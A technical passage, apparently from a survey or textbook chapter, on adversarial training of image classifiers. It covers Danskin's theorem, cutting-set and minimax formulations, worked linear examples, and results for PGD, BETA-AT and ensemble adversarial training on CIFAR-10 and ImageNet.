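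A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a local maximum. According to the same 2023 work, the gradient computed at a poor perturbation can be zero, which halts training although the worst-case loss is still high. For example, a hinge loss is exactly zero wherever the model is right by a wide enough margin, so if the search stops at such a point, the gradient there is zero even if a worse perturbation lies elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is still the true maximum of some smaller set S′ around it, so the theorem applies to S′ and the update lowers the loss for an adversary who stays inside S′. That is a weaker claim, because the loss on perturbations in the rest of S may go up.

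Full guarantees exist only in simpler settings. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove that the PGD search converges for two-layer networks if the adversary maximises a modified loss, and they bound the number of training steps when a linear boundary separates the data. For ordinary deep networks, the evidence for adversarial training is empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an approximate search, but that training still seems to work against the kind of perturbation used in training.

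### Ties between perturbations

Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, found an error that remains even when the search is perfect. Mądry and colleagues had claimed, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that every worst perturbation gives an update that lowers φ, whether or not others tie with it. When several perturbations tie, however, the theorem takes the form

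rate of change of φ in direction h = max over the tied δ of h·∇θL(θ, x + δ, y).

The argument in the corollary's proof is that φ rises along the gradient at one tied perturbation, so it must fall in the opposite direction. This is correct for a smooth function, but φ has a kink at a tie and can rise in both directions. Cevher's lecture gives the example φ(θ) = max of θδ for δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ ties. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update moves θ below zero, where |θ| is larger.

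In that example θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no update could have helped. With two parameters, the update can raise the worst-case loss when a better direction is available. Suppose two perturbations have losses of

1 + θ₁ + 3θ₂ and 1 + θ₁ − 3θ₂.

At θ = (0, 0) both losses equal 1. The gradient for the first perturbation is (1, 3), and a step of size 0.1 against it gives θ = (−0.1, −0.3). The first loss falls to 0, but the second rises to 1.8. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses to 0.9.

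Latorre and colleagues propose a method along these lines, called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as collecting a finite number of adversarial examples, computing the parameter gradient at each, and solving a small optimisation problem to find the weights for combining the gradients. In the two-parameter example, the best weights are one half each.

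Near-ties cause the same trouble as exact ties. If the second perturbation starts with a loss of 0.99 instead of 1, the usual update lowers the worst loss only for steps smaller than 0.00125, and any larger step raises it. Slides for a seminar by Cevher, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, suggest that such near-ties are common. In them, searches from different starting points ended at perturbations that were well apart but had similar losses, all far above the clean loss.

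The error seems to have done little harm in practice. On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD and made networks robust faster early in training, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network). With ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, a co-author of that work, told his students in 2023 that the missing guarantee of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

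Convex problems offer a partial explanation. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the gradient at any tied perturbation is a subgradient of φ, the slope of a straight line or plane that touches φ from below. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on this version of the theorem. Individual subgradient steps may raise φ, but the method still approaches the minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably. In the |θ| example, θ jumps back and forth across zero by less and less. The convex result makes the behaviour of deep networks less surprising, but it proves nothing about them because their loss is not convex in the parameters.

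### The linear case, worked in full

For logistic regression the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the score be w·x, and leave out the constant term for simplicity. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which falls as the margin y w·x grows, so the adversary wants to make the margin as small as possible. A perturbation δ changes it by y w·δ. By the same bound that gave FGSM, the lowest possible value of this change is −ε‖w‖₁, at δ\* = −yε·sign(w). Substituting gives

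max over δ of log(1 + exp(−y w·(x + δ))) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

The right-hand side no longer contains an adversary. It is ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a similar formula, but their printed version also multiplies the penalty by y, which gives the penalty the wrong sign for examples labelled −1.

Danskin's theorem can be checked here by direct calculation. Let s be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label at the perturbed input. Differentiating the closed form with respect to w gives

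s·(−yx + ε·sign(w)) = −ys·(x − yε·sign(w)) = −ys·(x + δ\*),

and this is the ordinary logistic gradient at the input x + δ\*. The calculation requires every weight to be non-zero. If a weight is exactly zero, changing the corresponding pixel has no effect on the loss, so all values of that pixel's perturbation tie. A penalty on ‖w‖₁ pushes weights towards zero, which means that training heads straight for the ties that Latorre and colleagues warn about. It does no lasting harm here, because the robust loss is convex in w.

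(Convexity helps a program that takes small gradient steps. When each side instead plays its full best response in turn, training may never settle even for a linear classifier, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023).)

The gradient also shows which weights training keeps. For a pixel i with a positive weight, one example contributes −s·(yxᵢ − ε) to the gradient. Descent therefore raises the weight only if yxᵢ, the pixel's agreement with the label, exceeds ε on average over the examples, weighted by s. If a pixel predicts the label reliably but weakly, with an average agreement below ε, descent drives its weight to zero, because the adversary can reverse the pixel's contribution within the budget.

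The robust loss resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but its penalty is inside the logarithm and so fades when the model is confidently right. If ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the penalty raises the loss by only 0.011 (from 0.007 to 0.018) for an example that the model gets right with a margin of 5, but by nearly 1 (from 5.01 to 6.00) for an example that it gets wrong with a margin of −5. Ordinary L1 regularisation would add 1 in both cases.

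Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for maxout networks on handwritten digits. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% training error. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit. They attribute the difference to L1 regularisation overestimating the damage an adversary can do, especially in a network with several layers.

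### Networks and the gradient penalty

A network's inner maximum has no closed form, but the linear approximation behind FGSM gives an approximate one. The largest value of ∇ₓL·δ over the ℓ∞ ball is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁.

To first order, adversarial training adds a penalty on how steeply the loss rises around each training image. Differentiating this penalty directly would require second derivatives. Training on FGSM examples imposes the penalty with little computation because it evaluates the ordinary gradient at x + ε·sign(∇ₓL) instead.

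The approximation fails when the slope of the loss changes within the ball. Suppose the loss along one coordinate is 50δ², with ε = 0.2. The slope at δ = 0 is zero, so the penalty is zero, but the loss at the edge of the ball is 2. A model can therefore have no gradient penalty at a training image even though its loss rises steeply a short distance away. For a smooth loss, the first correction to the formula is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. This correction can reach ½ε² times the sum of the absolute values of H's entries. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9.4 million entries, so even slight curvature can add up if the terms in δᵀHδ have the same sign.

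How much this matters depends on ε. Mądry and colleagues observed that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. When ε was larger, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

### Penalising the length of the decision boundary

The worst-case problem can also be understood geometrically, most clearly for two classes and a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An input has a worst-case loss of 1 if the model misclassifies it or if an allowed perturbation can move it across the decision boundary. The robust error is therefore the ordinary error plus the share of correctly classified inputs within ε of the boundary. For small ε, those inputs lie in a thin strip whose area is proportional to ε times the boundary's length, and parts of the strip with more data add more to the error. Suppose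 data cover a square of side 1 evenly, the classifier is right everywhere, and ε = 0.01 in Euclidean distance. A straight boundary across the square then puts about 2% of inputs at risk, and a winding boundary five times as long puts about 10% at risk, provided that its bends are wide compared with ε. So minimising the robust error means trading ordinary errors against boundary length, which favours boundaries that are short or run through regions with little data.

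### The capacity experiment

Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs more capacity, meaning a network that can represent more complicated functions, although a preference for short boundaries might suggest that a simpler network is enough. A straight line may separate two sets of points and still cut through the balls of radius ε around some of them. In that case, a boundary that keeps every ball on the correct side has to bend. They tested the idea in 2017.

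On MNIST they started from a small network, with convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters followed by a layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. The budget was ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide. They trained each network on clean images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. The last column of the table gives each CIFAR-10 network's average loss on the kind of example it was trained on. The other columns give accuracy on test images.

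| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

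Widening the network barely changed the loss on clean images, which the standard network already fitted, but it cut the loss on PGD examples by a factor of about 50. This is strong evidence that the worst-case problem on the training images needs more capacity than ordinary training does. The evidence that capacity makes a network robust on new images is much weaker, since accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by only 2.1 percentage points. By the ln 2 bound, a loss of 0.0218 means that the model misclassified at most about 3% of the training images under the 7-step attack used in training, but it misclassified half of the test images under the same attack.

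When trained on PGD examples, the smallest MNIST networks gave the same answer to every image, although they could learn to classify digits well from clean images. The min-max objective explains this. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, whatever the image, has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the image, a constant prediction is the better solution.

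This early experiment compared only two network widths on CIFAR-10, too few to show how robustness grows with size. It does show that a network large enough for the ordinary task can still be too small for the worst-case one.

### Predictions about the trained model

If the search finds the true inner maximum, a low training loss bounds the loss under every allowed perturbation of the training images, including those the search never visited. A new attack on those images should then do no better than the old one, provided it stays within the perturbation set. Under the enumeration view, one would instead expect failures away from the listed perturbations. If the search misses the maximum, the bound no longer holds, so the min-max prediction is only as reliable as the attack used in training.

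The loss surface around the training images should also become flatter. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the worst loss in a ball is M, the loss everywhere in the ball lies between 0 and M. When M is small, the loss must be nearly constant across the whole ball, whereas the gradient penalty alone constrains the slope only at the centre.

A network should need more capacity to reach a low training loss on adversarially perturbed images than on clean ones. If the network is too small, adversarial training should make it less accurate on clean images or stop it from learning altogether.

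The min-max objective covers only perturbations inside the chosen set. It can give the same value to a model that fails just beyond ε and to one that stays correct at twice that distance. Minimising the robust risk for 8/255 therefore gives no reason to expect that a change of 9/255 to one pixel, a small rotation or a new kind of blur will fool the model, or that it won't.

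## When training on a list solves the worst-case problem

A maximum is a compact way of writing many inequalities. The largest loss over a perturbation set is at most t exactly when the loss on each perturbation in it is at most t. For N training images, the min-max problem is therefore the same as this one:

minimise (t₁ + … + t_N)/N over θ and t₁, …, t_N,
subject to L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ≤ tᵢ for every image i and every δ in S.

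Written this way, the problem is an ordinary minimisation with one constraint for each perturbation of each image, and no inner maximisation. Training on a list that omits some perturbations drops their constraints, so the lowest possible loss can't be higher than in the full problem. If a model solves this smaller problem, and a search of the whole set finds no perturbation worse than those on the list, the model also solves the full problem, however many perturbations the list omits.

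### An example with one adjustable weight

A small linear model shows which lists work. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is y·(1, 0.2), so the first feature predicts the label strongly and the second weakly. The adversary may change each feature by up to ε = 0.3. The model's weights are (1, w), and training may only choose w, between −1 and 1. The two classes are mirror images, so it is enough to follow y = 1. A perturbation (a, b) then gives the margin

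(1 + a) + w(0.2 + b),

and a larger margin means a lower logistic loss.

For a fixed w the margin is linear in a and b, so its lowest value over the square of allowed perturbations occurs at a corner. The adversary always gains by taking a = −0.3, which leaves two corners that matter:

- (−0.3, −0.3), with margin 0.7 − 0.1w, is the worst when w is positive.
- (−0.3, +0.3), with margin 0.7 + 0.5w, is the worst when w is negative.

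The worst-case margin is therefore 0.7 + 0.2w − 0.3|w|. It is highest at w = 0, where it equals 0.7. The best robust model gives the second feature zero weight, because the adversary can reverse it.

For any linear model whose loss is a convex function of the score, checking the corners of the ℓ∞ ball is enough to find the worst perturbation. Every perturbation in the ball is a weighted average of corners, and a convex function's value at an average of points is at most its largest value at those points. The largest loss over the finite list of corners therefore equals the largest loss over the whole ball. A deep network's loss is generally not convex in the pixels, so a perturbation inside the ball can be worse than every corner.

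A complete list can still give the wrong model if training averages over it. The average logistic loss over all four corners is 0.322 at w = 0 and 0.279 at w = 1, and training on it selects w = 1, with a worst margin of 0.6. The four values of b cancel out, so on average the second feature looks as useful as it does on clean data. (Tramèr and Boneh's "average" and "max" strategies for training against several kinds of perturbation differ in the same way.)

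A list with only the corner (−0.3, −0.3) does worse. The margin there, 0.7 − 0.1w, is highest at w = −1, which gives a margin of 0.8 at the listed corner but only 0.2 at the other corner. Training makes the second feature's weight negative because the feature points the wrong way on this list.

### How few perturbations are enough

Only two corners determined the best value of w. In a convex problem with v variables, at most v constraints determine the lowest value. This is a standard consequence of Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets. The constrained problem above has p + N variables, which are the p parameters and one bound tᵢ per image. Each image needs at least one constraint to keep its bound from falling without limit, so at most p other constraints matter.

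For a two-class linear model with 3,073 parameters and 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10's size, some list of at most 53,073 perturbed images, about one per training image, therefore gives the same minimum loss as the full list of 50,000 × 2^3072 corners. But the right perturbations depend on the solution, so nobody can write them down before training.

### Adding the worst violation to the list

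*Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes a way to build the list during the optimisation. Mutapcic and Boyd wrote for engineers who must choose a design without knowing some of its conditions exactly, and they point out that the underlying ideas were already old.

1. Start with a list that holds only the clean inputs.
2. Fit the model fully to the list, minimising the worst loss on it.
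3. With the model fixed, search the whole perturbation set for the worst perturbation.
4. If it violates a constraint by more than a small tolerance, add it to the list and return to item 2. Otherwise stop.

In the example, the method needs three fits.

| Fit | Chosen w | Lowest margin on the list | Worst margin in the set | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | (−0.3, −0.3) |
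| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | (−0.3, +0.3) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | nothing |

The margin on the list is always at least as good as the best achievable worst-case margin, and it cannot rise as the list grows. After the second fit, the best achievable worst-case margin must lie between 0.6, which the first model reached, and 0.8. At the third fit the two columns agree, which proves that w = 0 is optimal. The final list contains three of the infinitely many perturbations.

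The proof that the method stops is short. Suppose that a model violates some constraint by more than the tolerance V. The constraint then goes on the list, so every later model satisfies it. If the constraint's value changes by at most G per unit of distance between models, every later model must be more than V/G away from this one. All the models that the method visits are therefore at least that far apart, and a ball of radius R in n dimensions has room for at most (2RG/V + 1)^n of them. (The printed bound lacks the 2, because the proof takes the diameter of a small ball for its radius.)

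This bound is enormous for a model with many parameters, but Mutapcic and Boyd found that the method usually stops far sooner. In one test they chose the signal weights for 40 antennas, each of which might be up to 0.03 wavelengths out of place in two directions. The method converged in 20 rounds and had a very good design after 10. The robust design did worse than the ordinary one when every antenna was exactly in place. In that case, the ordinary design kept the gain in unwanted directions down to 0.0026, compared with at least 1 in the wanted direction, while the robust design allowed 0.205. In the worst case, the robust design allowed 0.212.

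The convergence proof doesn't assume that the loss is convex in the parameters. Convexity only makes the full fit in item 2 practical. In principle the proof also covers neural networks, but it requires an exact fit and an exact search, and neither is available in deep learning. An approximate search can underestimate the worst violation and so stop the method too early. One of the approximate searches that Mutapcic and Boyd suggest has the same formula as FGSM, which was published five years later. They propose starting a further search from the point it finds.

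### What happens when old entries disappear

Adversarial training differs from the cutting-set method in two ways. It replaces each image's perturbation instead of adding a new one to a list, and it takes a small gradient step instead of fitting the model fully. In the example, replacing the perturbations does harm, but taking small steps undoes most of it.

Suppose that training keeps only the newest corner but still fits the model fully to it. Starting from w = 1, the worst corner is (−0.3, −0.3), and fitting to it gives w = −1. The worst corner is then (−0.3, +0.3), and fitting to that gives w = 1 again. The weight keeps alternating between 1 and −1, the ends of its range, because each fit protects the model against the new corner but leaves it vulnerable to the one just discarded. The worst margin alternates between 0.6 and 0.2 and never reaches 0.7.

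The swing is much smaller when the steps are small. Suppose we start from w = 1 and take gradient steps on the logistic loss with a step size of 0.1, finding the worst corner again before each step. The weight falls to zero after about 290 updates and then stays between about −0.003 and 0.017, so from then on the worst margin never falls below 0.698. A refreshed list with one entry per image can therefore come close to solving the worst-case problem, provided that the model changes little between refreshes.

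Mutapcic and Boyd tried less drastic pruning, keeping at most 250 entries in a problem with 50 variables. Progress was slower and more erratic, but the method still converged to the optimum. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) replaces the full fits with much faster gradient-type steps, because solving the whole problem again each time can take too much computation.

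### A zero-sum game on a finite list

Another remedy is to keep every entry but change its weight in training. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, study this for an adversary who can turn each input into one of at most k altered versions. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner tries to lower its error rate and the adversary tries to raise it. The learner chooses a mixture of classifiers and draws one at random to answer. For each input, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over the altered versions.

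For a finite game like this, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of play does not matter if both sides may randomise. The lowest error that the learner can guarantee equals the highest error that the adversary can force. Feige and colleagues find nearly optimal strategies for both sides with a multiplicative-weights algorithm:

1. Give each altered version of each training input a weight of 1.
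2. Divide the weights by their total for each input, so that they form a probability distribution over its versions.
3. Use an ordinary learner to find the classifier with the fewest errors on the weighted data.
4. Multiply the weight of every version that this classifier gets wrong by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number.
5. Repeat items 2 to 4 for T rounds. The learner's final strategy is to pick one of the T classifiers at random, with equal probability.

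The algorithm keeps separate weights for each input, so it stores only Nk weights even though there are k^N possible combinations of attacks on N inputs. Feige and colleagues prove that T = 4N·ln k/τ² rounds bring both strategies to within τ of optimal on the training data. This number is polynomial but can still be large. With 50,000 images, four versions of each and τ = 0.1, it is about 28 million rounds, each requiring a full training run.

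The guarantee extends to new inputs if the training set has at least log(|H|/q)/τ⁴ examples, where |H| is the number of available classifiers and q is the allowed probability of failure. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour later improved this bound for finite classes.

In the two-feature example, no allowed w makes an error, so the payoff has to be the margin, which the learner maximises. We consider only the two extreme models and the two corners that matter.

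| Corner | w = 1 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (−0.3, +0.3) | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If the adversary plays the first corner with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 1/6, both models have an average margin of 0.7, and the learner cannot do better. If the learner mixes the two models equally, the average margin is 0.7 at both corners, and the adversary cannot do better. The average of the two models is w = 0, the robust solution.

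Ordinary training on a fixed list can solve the worst-case problem exactly if the list contains the right perturbations and weights them by the adversary's probabilities. With weights of 5/6 and 1/6 on the two corners, the weighted logistic loss has its minimum at w = 0, whereas equal weights give w = 1. Suitable weights exist whenever the loss is convex in the parameters, because some weighted average of the slopes of the tied losses must then be zero at the solution. Here the slopes are proportional to 1 and −5, so the weights are in the ratio of five to one.

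Plain data augmentation gives every entry the same weight. Adversarial training with small steps finds roughly the right weights by itself. In the example, once w is close to zero, each step down is about a fifth as long as each step up, so the loop must visit the first corner about five times as often as the second.

### Why alternating training can fail

Balcan and colleagues analyse the swing for linear classifiers in general. In their game, the adversary perturbs each example by at most ε in the ℓ∞ norm, and the defender chooses the weights. The loss is the sum of the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1, and a penalty λ‖w‖²/2 on the weights. Given the label y, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then move its mean to zero or past it. In the two-feature example, the second feature is non-robust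 because 0.2 is less than 0.3.

Balcan and colleagues model adversarial training as alternating best responses. The adversary chooses the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the defender then fits the model fully to the perturbed data. They prove that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature can't keep its sign after the next round. As in the example, the perturbation pushes the feature's mean to the other side of zero, so the best model for the perturbed data uses the feature in reverse.

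The weights could still converge if the flips shrank over time, so the non-convergence theorem needs more conditions. It assumes that one feature equals the label with probability p and that many others predict the label weakly, with means below ε/2. If there are enough weak features and the penalty λ is large enough, training keeps a substantial share of the weight on them in every round, and the weights never converge.

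The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The adversary moves each robust feature by ε against the label, but moves each non-robust feature only by its mean, so that the feature carries no information on average. The defender then does best by giving the non-robust features zero weight. The adversary has no reason to move them further, because perturbing a feature with zero weight changes nothing. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same weights, with zero weight on the non-robust features.

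In the example, the equilibrium perturbation is (−0.3, −0.2), the average of the two worst corners with weights 5/6 and 1/6. If this is the only entry on the list, the margin is 0.7 for every w, so the penalty on the weights selects w = 0. One perturbation per image can therefore be enough even with full fits, but it is milder than the one the attack would choose.

To reach the equilibrium, Balcan and colleagues substitute the formula for the worst perturbation, −yε·sign(w), into the loss and minimise the result directly. They call this optimal adversarial training and prove that its solutions also put no weight on non-robust features. They compared the two methods on artificial data with one robust feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01. The perturbation budget was 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust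 accuracy, while optimal adversarial training reached 70% on both, about as much as the robust feature allows.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with the direct method and 20% with alternation.

The failure depends on how far the defender moves between attacks. When Balcan and colleagues took one gradient step per round on the digits, the two methods were about equally robust. Compared with one step, the robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps per round and almost 20 points lower with three. Danskin's theorem explains the agreement at one step, since both methods then follow the same gradient wherever no weight is exactly zero. The usual training loop also takes one step per attack, so Balcan and colleagues'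 theorem is a warning about full refits rather than a proof that standard adversarial training fails. They acknowledge that players may not find their optimal moves in practice, and they leave neural networks, where the worst perturbation has no formula, to future work.

### Randomised classifiers

The equilibrium above involves no randomness, but other versions of the game have no such equilibrium. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) considers two-class problems in which the adversary incurs a small penalty for moving points, for instance because each query to the classifier risks detection. This adversary attacks only the points that it can push across the decision boundary. After the attack, the strip next to the boundary contains hardly any points of the class that the classifier predicts there, so the defender's best reply is to swap the predicted label in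 that strip. This moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one, and for any pair of deterministic choices, one player can do better by switching.

Without the penalty, the adversary moves every point towards the boundary, even points that will never cross it, and the game can have a trivial equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues say this difference is why their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Their adversary also keeps attacking when it can't change the prediction.

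Pinot and colleagues proved that for any single classifier, there is a mixture of classifiers, dependent on that classifier, that does better in the game with the penalty. They also built such a mixture for CIFAR-10 and measured 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to it, against 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Like all accuracies under attack, these are upper bounds, and a random defence makes it harder for an attack to find its best perturbation.

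Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise. Their introductory example has half the data at 0 with label −1, a quarter at −1 with label +1, and a quarter at 1 with label +1. The adversary may move a point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. The adversary can make either of them wrong on every point. If the defender tosses a coin between them, the error rate falls to 3/4, because a point that starts at 0 has to move left or right without knowing which classifier it will meet. If the adversary also tosses a coin for each such point, neither side can do better with the choices it has. (A classifier that always answers −1 would have an error rate of only 1/2, so the example demonstrates the value of mixing these two classifiers, not the best defence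 available.)

The general theorem extends the minimax result for finite lists to infinite perturbation sets and classes of classifiers. For any bounded, non-negative loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition, it doesn't matter which side plays first if both may randomise. The adversary always has a best strategy, but the defender may only be able to approach one, so Meunier and colleagues speak of approximate equilibria. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) uses their result to show that a mixed equilibrium exists in a slightly different version of the game.

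Mixing adds nothing when the loss is convex in the parameters, because a defender can average the parameters instead. In the two-feature example, a coin toss between w = 1 and w = −1 has an expected logistic loss of 0.431 at the worse corner, compared with 0.403 for the single model w = 0. With neural networks, averaging two good sets of parameters may produce a bad network, so a mixture can have a lower worst-case loss than any single network in the class.

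### Whether attacker and defender should share a loss

All these results assume that the inner problem maximises the right quantity. Robey, Latorre, Pappas, Hassani and Cevher dispute this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). The defender cares about classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because this error jumps between two values, its gradient is zero or undefined, so gradient descent can't use it. Training instead uses a smooth substitute, or surrogate, such as cross-entropy.

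A defender can minimise a surrogate because, when suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it also limits the error. Maximising the surrogate may not help an attacker, since raising an upper bound need not raise the error itself, as in the earlier example of the dog picture. An attacker should therefore maximise the error or a lower bound on it.

They show that the second option is possible if the attacker maximises the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct one's, as in their training method described earlier. If the largest gap over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative, no adversarial example exists, counting a tie as a correct answer. Each gap is smooth enough for gradient methods. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation found,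 so the two players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

The resulting attack is called BETA, short for "best targeted attack", and training on it is called BETA-AT. On CIFAR-10, BETA runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong class. The table compares BETA-AT with PGD training on a ResNet-18, a standard residual network. Each cell gives accuracy at the best point in training and at the end.

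| Training | Clean | 40-step PGD | BETA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% → 83.2% | 45.9% → 39.5% | 43.6% → 40.2% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4% → 85.3% | 45.2% → 45.0% | 44.5% → 44.4% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1% → 81.7% | 49.2% → 48.7% | 46.9% → 45.9% |

These attacks confirm the later decline of PGD training, known as robust overfitting. Cevher and his co-workers attribute it to the shared surrogate and conclude that their formulation eliminates it. The experiment supports the observation better than their explanation, because BETA-AT both changes the attacker's loss and searches nine times as often, and the comparison includes no PGD training with nine restarts to separate the two effects.

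Used as an attack on nine published robust models, BETA with 30 steps gave accuracy estimates within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that used 100 iterations and five restarts. An existing targeted attack with the same 30 steps matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models, so aiming at each wrong class in turn seems to matter more than the new algorithm.

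The objection has limits in theory too. With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the gap rises, so both attackers choose the same perturbations and the two-feature example is unaffected. With more classes, a robust risk well below ln 2 still keeps the robust error low, provided the search finds the true maximum of the cross-entropy. In that case, Cevher and his co-workers' claim that training on the surrogate guarantees no improvement in robustness is too strong. Their criticism is fairer for networks like the ResNet-18s in the table, which misclassify more than half the test images under PGD and BETA, so their robust risk is too high for the bound to guarantee much. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the work as a chapter, still presents the shared surrogate as a fundamental flaw.

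## Perturbations in the set that training never tried

Unlike the cutting-set method, adversarial training of a deep network never checks the whole perturbation set, so researchers have to test afterwards whether the perturbations used in training protect against the rest of the set. They keep the norm and ε the same and change only how they search for perturbations. The enumeration view predicts that a new search will find many errors, while the min-max view predicts few if the training attack came close to the worst loss.

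### A model that weakens its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training on FGSM examples can reach a low loss in two ways. The model may classify every point in the ball correctly, or the gradient at the clean image may lead FGSM to a harmless perturbation while a harmful one lies elsewhere in the ball. They call the second case a degenerate minimum, and it can't be distinguished from real robustness by the training loss.

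A made-up loss for a single pixel shows how this can happen. Let δ run from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

(1 − δ)²(0.1 + 0.3δ + δ²).

At the clean image the loss is 0.1 and its slope is +0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is zero. FGSM training would therefore measure no loss for this model, even though the loss at δ = −1 is 3.2. A search that takes small steps from a random starting point would climb to δ = −1 whenever it started below about −0.07, which is nearly half the time.

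Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Their one-step attack, a variant of FGSM with perturbations of up to 16/256, pushes the image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The loss it produced was on average 19% of the loss from an iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat around the images.

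The table gives error rates on ImageNet test images.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The network looks almost immune to the attack used in training, but perturbations computed on a different network do more damage than those computed from its own gradient. In the last two rows, replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random step makes the attack on this network stronger, so a first step along the gradient at the clean image is less useful than a random one.

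Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They raised Inception v4's error rate to 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. So training had made the cases themselves easier, rather than only teaching the network the answers to a list of hard ones. This can happen only if the list is refreshed during training, because the current model's gradient is then used to generate each new entry.

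Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from other fixed, pre-trained networks. The training program picks the source at random for each batch. They then attacked the trained network with perturbations computed on three further networks not used in training. The highest error rate over 20 such attacks was 34.0%, compared with 40.8% for the network trained only on its own perturbations. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training lowered the highest error rate from 34.5% to 27.0%. That larger network came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the model.

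Attackers with access to the model's gradients did about as much damage as before if they used several steps or a random first step. The enumeration view predicts this, because training on perturbations from other networks protects against similar perturbations from similar networks but not against a new search of the ball.

### Catastrophic overfitting

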